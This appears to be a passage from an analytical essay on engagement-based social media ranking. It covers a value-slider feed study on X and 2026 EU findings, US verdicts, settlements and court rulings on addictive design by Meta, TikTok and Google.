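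Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and reputation a weight of −0.5. A post thanking a hospital ward scores 5 for caring and 0 for reputation, for a total of 5. A post boasting about a large donation scores 4 for caring and 6 for reputation, for a total of 4 − 3 = 1. The first post ranks higher even if the second would attract more replies.

The language model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a typical human rater. The model is therefore about as reliable as one human rater, but an error of nearly a point on this scale could easily change the order of similar posts.

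The researchers tested whether users could see the effect of these settings. In the first experiment, 141 US users of X compared two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value that was important to them. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 90% when the value was caring, but only 47% when it was avoiding upsetting others.

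In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider later recognized their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. People didn't report significantly more effort when they could use more sliders, though some who had all 19 found the choice overwhelming. A system that offers a few sliders first and the rest on request might suit most users.

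Among the 47 people who could adjust every slider, the new order of posts had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation doesn't quite establish that, because sorting posts by anything unrelated to X's ranking would also give a result near zero. The comparison also covers only the order of posts that X's ranker had already selected.

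Users may also recognize a feed without enjoying it. The sliders increased the presence of every value, especially those concerned with other people's welfare, whereas X's own ranking had been strongest on pleasure and novelty. Some users may have been describing the reader they would like to be. If so, a feed full of worthy posts could send them to a more tempting app, as the lecture does in the temptation model. Researchers could test this by giving a random group of users the sliders for several weeks, recording where their time goes, and asking them whether it was well spent.

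Sliders are also a crude way to show what somebody wants. A user may want to see caring in political posts but not in posts about football, and 19 general settings can't express that distinction. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people describe what they want in words, an approach that *CTRL-Rec* (2025) also explores.

For someone who struggles with temptation, a setting has an advantage over refusing posts one at a time, because she can choose it at lunchtime and it will still apply at midnight, when she is least able to resist. The advantage disappears if she can then undo the setting with one tap. A platform could prevent this by delaying changes until the next day, as the time limits in *Digital Addiction* did.

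## How regulators and courts judge compulsive use

Regulators and courts can sometimes make a platform drop watch time from its ranker or lock a user's settings until morning, which a user can't do herself. In 2026 several of them considered whether social media services exploit compulsion, mostly in cases about children. None directly applied the standard of reflective value. Under European law, the test is whether a company properly assessed and reduced the risks of its design, while American courts have considered whether a company was careless, misled the public or created a public nuisance. A company could therefore pass some of these tests with a feed that is badly wrong about what its users value, or fail with an accurate one because it hid some other danger.

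### Three findings by the European Commission

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess how their services may harm children's mental health and to act on the risks, as Computer Weekly explains. The European Commission therefore looks for gaps in a company's assessment and for safeguards that don't work, and it doesn't have to prove that a feed made any particular person ill.

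In February 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features can put users on "autopilot", and TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. In July the Commission made nearly the same case against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). In both investigations it drew on the company's risk reports and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts, including some in behavioral addiction.

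Night-time use and frequent opening are reasonable warning signs, but some people open an app often on purpose because they don't want to miss what their friends are doing. A company that sees these signs should still ask users whether they want to cut down.

The Commission also found that people easily dismiss both companies' time-management tools, including the ones Meta turns on by default for teenagers. Time limits reduced use in the *Digital Addiction* experiment even though most participants could override them, but they had set the limits themselves. Teenagers have less reason to obey reminders they didn't ask for.

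The third finding, in November, is the most relevant to ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The regulators had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because their concern was repetition.

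The three findings ask for different things:

| Finding | Changes sought to the recommender | Changes sought to other features |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's design, February | Adapt it (no details given) | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective breaks, including at night |
| Instagram and Facebook, July | Make it "less engagement-oriented" | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks |
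| TikTok's For You feed, November | Stop using viewing time; rely more on explicit preferences; test the algorithm regularly | Make user controls easier to find and use |

The Commission gives these as examples of remedies that would satisfy it. It counts push notifications among the problems in the first two cases, but none of the examples mentions them.

Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* is the source for the November remedies and the reasoning behind them. In the Commission's view, TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit choice to see less of something. Martin adds that, according to the Commission, tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Judging whether such a button works requires this kind of evidence, but outsiders can't check the result because the Commission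 is keeping its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

The criticism may not apply to every feed. Under X's August 2026 weights, a rise of one percentage point in the predicted chance of a "not interested" press lowers a post's score by 0.43, and it would take about 107 seconds of predicted viewing to offset that. TikTok could also give "not interested" presses more weight relative to viewing time without dropping viewing time. If it dropped viewing time, likes and comments would count for more, and comments are the signal that anger distorts most easily.

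Following users' explicit preferences also won't always protect them in the way the Commission wants. A girl with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about dieting. A feed that shows her those videos may still make her worse off, so a rule against harmful repetition needs some standard besides what users say they want.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told Martin and other journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. But a platform could add a survey prediction with too little weight to change the order of posts and still say it no longer relied solely on engagement.

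TikTok told Gizmodo that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless." According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, the company called the Commission's November statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the finding against Meta contestable and the decision easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

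All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If its final decision goes against a company, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### One plaintiff in Los Angeles

Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so American plaintiffs have sued over the design of the service instead.

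On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley G.M., who had started watching YouTube at 6 and using Instagram at 9. Her lawyers argued that features like infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations had caused her anxiety and depression. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for 40 hours over nine days and awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and the rest from Google. *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms* (Lima-Strong, 2026) reports that jurors also found that the companies had acted maliciously and fraudulently, and added $3 million in punitive damages.

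The jury saw internal messages from both companies. An Instagram employee had written "We're basically pushers" and claimed that people were binging so much they could no longer feel the reward. According to a strategy memo that Common Dreams attributes to YouTube, winning over teenagers meant bringing them in as "tweens".

Such documents are good evidence of what people inside a company believed, which matters a lot when a jury decides whether the company acted with malice. They are weaker evidence of what the product did. The employee's remark about reward is a theory about users' brains, and nothing in the quoted message suggests that anyone had tested it. The plaintiff's lawyers also picked these messages from a much larger record. The full results of an internal experiment such as Meta's Project Mercury would be more informative, if the company released them.

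Kaley was the first of nearly 2,500 plaintiffs in the consolidated case to go to trial. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled with her before the trial began.

### New Mexico: engagement as a nuisance

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by making misleading statements and taking unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The penalty was $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each.

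This verdict offers fairly little evidence about feeds. Lima-Strong notes that the case focused on sexual predators, and state investigators had gathered evidence by posing as children online. The state also accused Meta of hiding the dangers of addiction. Meta disputes that social media addiction exists, though its executives acknowledged "problematic use" at trial, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). A company can lose this kind of case because of what it told the public, regardless of how well its ranker models people.

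In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, considered whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a claim that governments have traditionally brought over blocked roads and polluted rivers. He ruled on August 6 that they were, because their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this harms teenagers (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, 2026). He compared the platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls to families, schools and hospitals. Meta had argued that it interfered with no public right comparable to clean air or water, and that teenagers also use other apps (Hay, Knauth and Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026).

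Research on college students gives some support to the comparison with pollution. Many of them would pay to have TikTok or Instagram switched off across their campus even though they didn't use it themselves. But that harm comes from everyone else being on the platform, so better ranking might do little to reduce it.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment. He also ordered Meta to hide like counts from minors, pause their notifications at night and during school hours, and limit their combined time on Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*.

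Biedscheid identified the pursuit of engagement as the nuisance but didn't order any change to the ranking algorithm. The state had asked for one, arguing that the algorithm creates harmful feedback loops. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech as reasons he could not grant this request or restrict infinite scroll and autoplay.

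Lawyers have read the ruling in different ways. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* cites it as finding that Section 230 does not protect a platform's algorithms and engagement features. The two accounts would be compatible if Section 230 let the state recover money for harm caused by a design but stopped the judge from ordering a new design.

Ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, so the limit will stop a teenager who happily spends four hours a day talking to friends but won't affect one who watches for an hour every night after resolving not to. It also allows nine hours a day for ten days. A cap on hours is at least easy to enforce if Meta can tell who is under 18, which is uncertain.

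*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order would last five years and apply only in New Mexico. At the time of the report, Meta had no deadline for making the changes and had said it would appeal. The state's attorney general expected the appeal to take months, if not years.

### The states settle

In a larger case, 29 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding this from the public and illegally collecting data on children under 13. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026 and ended without a judgment about a week later, when Meta agreed to settle with 47 states.

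Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026) lists the main terms, which include a "hard cap" on children's daily time, pauses during use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on like counts. An independent auditor will assess whether the measures work, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The reported terms cover the length and timing of use and some controls on harmful material, but not the signals the feed uses to rank posts.

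The auditor could be the most useful part. If Meta introduced the daily cap at randomly chosen dates for different teenagers, the auditor could measure how it affected their sleep and mood, and whether they just moved to TikTok. Counting hours saved on Instagram would show only that the cap reduced time spent there.

The Korea Times says Meta will release about 30% of the settlement money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and pay a matching sum. Boston 25 News' *Meta to pay up to $17.1 billion in settlement* (2026) describes the condition slightly differently and adds Snap to the list. Both versions address the risk that a company that limits only its own service will lose users to a competitor.

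Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement doesn't establish that they were true. The states wanted about $200 billion, and a 9% chance of losing the whole sum would have an expected cost of $18 billion, more than Meta agreed to pay. The deal needed the judge's approval when the states announced it in late August, and it didn't resolve school districts' claims.

### A mirror of users' interests

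On August 5, the day before the New Mexico ruling, federal judge Edward Davila in California took nearly the opposite view of whether the Constitution protects a feed. California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's verifiable consent, and restricts notifications. Meta, Google, YouTube and TikTok had asked Davila to block the law while they challenged it, arguing that choosing what to recommend is a form of speech.

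Davila refused. In the passage that Mondaq quotes, he likened the feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He contrasted this with the moral judgments that platforms express in their community guidelines on what users may post. In his view, a feed that responds to a user's behavior doesn't carry the company's own message.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, presents the ruling as a choice between treating the feed as a mirror and treating it as free speech. The judge's argument doesn't depend on feeds inferring people's preferences correctly, an assumption that would contradict most of the evidence about anger and habit. The legal question was whose message the feed carries, and an inference about a user isn't a message from the company, even if it is mistaken. If a system infers that a woman enjoys lies about her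 town because she keeps rebutting them, the inference is wrong, but it isn't a statement that the company approves of the lies. The word "perceived" also leaves room for error.

A recommender also differs from a mirror in that people at the company choose its weights. When X cut the weight of a reply, it changed what a user would see even if the user had not changed. Platforms can fairly argue that such choices are editorial. But to make that argument, they would have to say that their weights express a view about what people ought to see, which is hard to reconcile with their usual claim to be matching people's interests.

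Davila ruled against the companies again on August 21, refusing to pause SB 976 (Field, 2026, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had already upheld the law against an earlier challenge in September 2025. These rulings decide only whether the state may enforce the law while the case goes on, not whether personalised feeds are bad for children.

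### Does liability for design reach speech?

Critics say that regulating a feed means regulating the posts in it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in September that SB 976 violates teenagers' own First Amendment right to receive recommended posts from other people (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that under Davila's reasoning, the First Amendment protects a platform when it removes a post but not when it recommends one. He also disputes the science behind the law and warns that enforcing it will require intrusive age checks.

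The objection also applies to the jury verdicts. Infinite scroll and autoplay hold people only because of the content they deliver. If a jury can award damages because a feed was too absorbing, a cautious company may respond by showing less of whatever absorbs people, including good journalism and music.

This seems right about ranking, where changing the signals changes which posts people see. It is much less convincing about a rule against notifications at 2 a.m., which doesn't change where any post appears. Breaks and time limits fall in between, since they apply to all posts alike but keep people from seeing some of them. Biedscheid's order roughly follows this division, though he also ruled out restrictions on autoplay and infinite scroll.

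SB 976 is blunter than the Commission's November finding. On Masnick's reading, it covers almost any recommender with some personalization, so a company would need a parent's consent for a feed retrained to favor videos that people call worth their time, just as it would for one that maximizes viewing. The law therefore gives companies little reason to improve their feeds for minors.

Writing a better standard into law is hard. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered another California statute, which restricted uses of children's data that were materially detrimental to them or not in their best interests. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the court found these terms unconstitutionally vague because it was unclear whether sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings would count. (Johnson works for Common Sense Media,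 which supported the law.) A statute requiring platforms to serve a user's considered interests would probably face the same objection. Hours of use and the presence of autoplay are poorer measures of compulsion, but a company can tell whether it has complied with rules based on them.

### What a verdict shows about causation

A civil jury in the United States generally decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. The Los Angeles jurors concluded by that standard that negligent design had harmed one woman, Kaley. Their judgment deserves some weight because they heard her testify and saw documents that no outside researcher could have obtained. But nobody could observe how she would have grown up without Instagram and YouTube, and a lawsuit, unlike an experiment, has no comparison group.

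The verdict also doesn't show how much of the harm the recommender caused. Her lawyers blamed infinite scrolling, recommendations and Instagram's "beauty filters", which she said made her feel unattractive, and any of these could have done most of the damage. A single verdict can't show how common such harm is, because people who sue over their injuries aren't a random sample of users.

For the same reason, the small average effects in deactivation experiments don't refute her claim. Suppose Facebook lowers the well-being of one user in 200 by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. Leaving would improve average well-being by 0.005 standard deviations. The 2020 Facebook experiment had a margin of error of about 0.03, so an effect this small would have been undetectable. Its participants were also old enough to vote, while Kaley was a child when she started.

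TikTok may hold more direct evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 was in that group. If TikTok assigned users to the group at random, comparing them with other users would show the average effect of the safeguards, but not whether they would have saved him.
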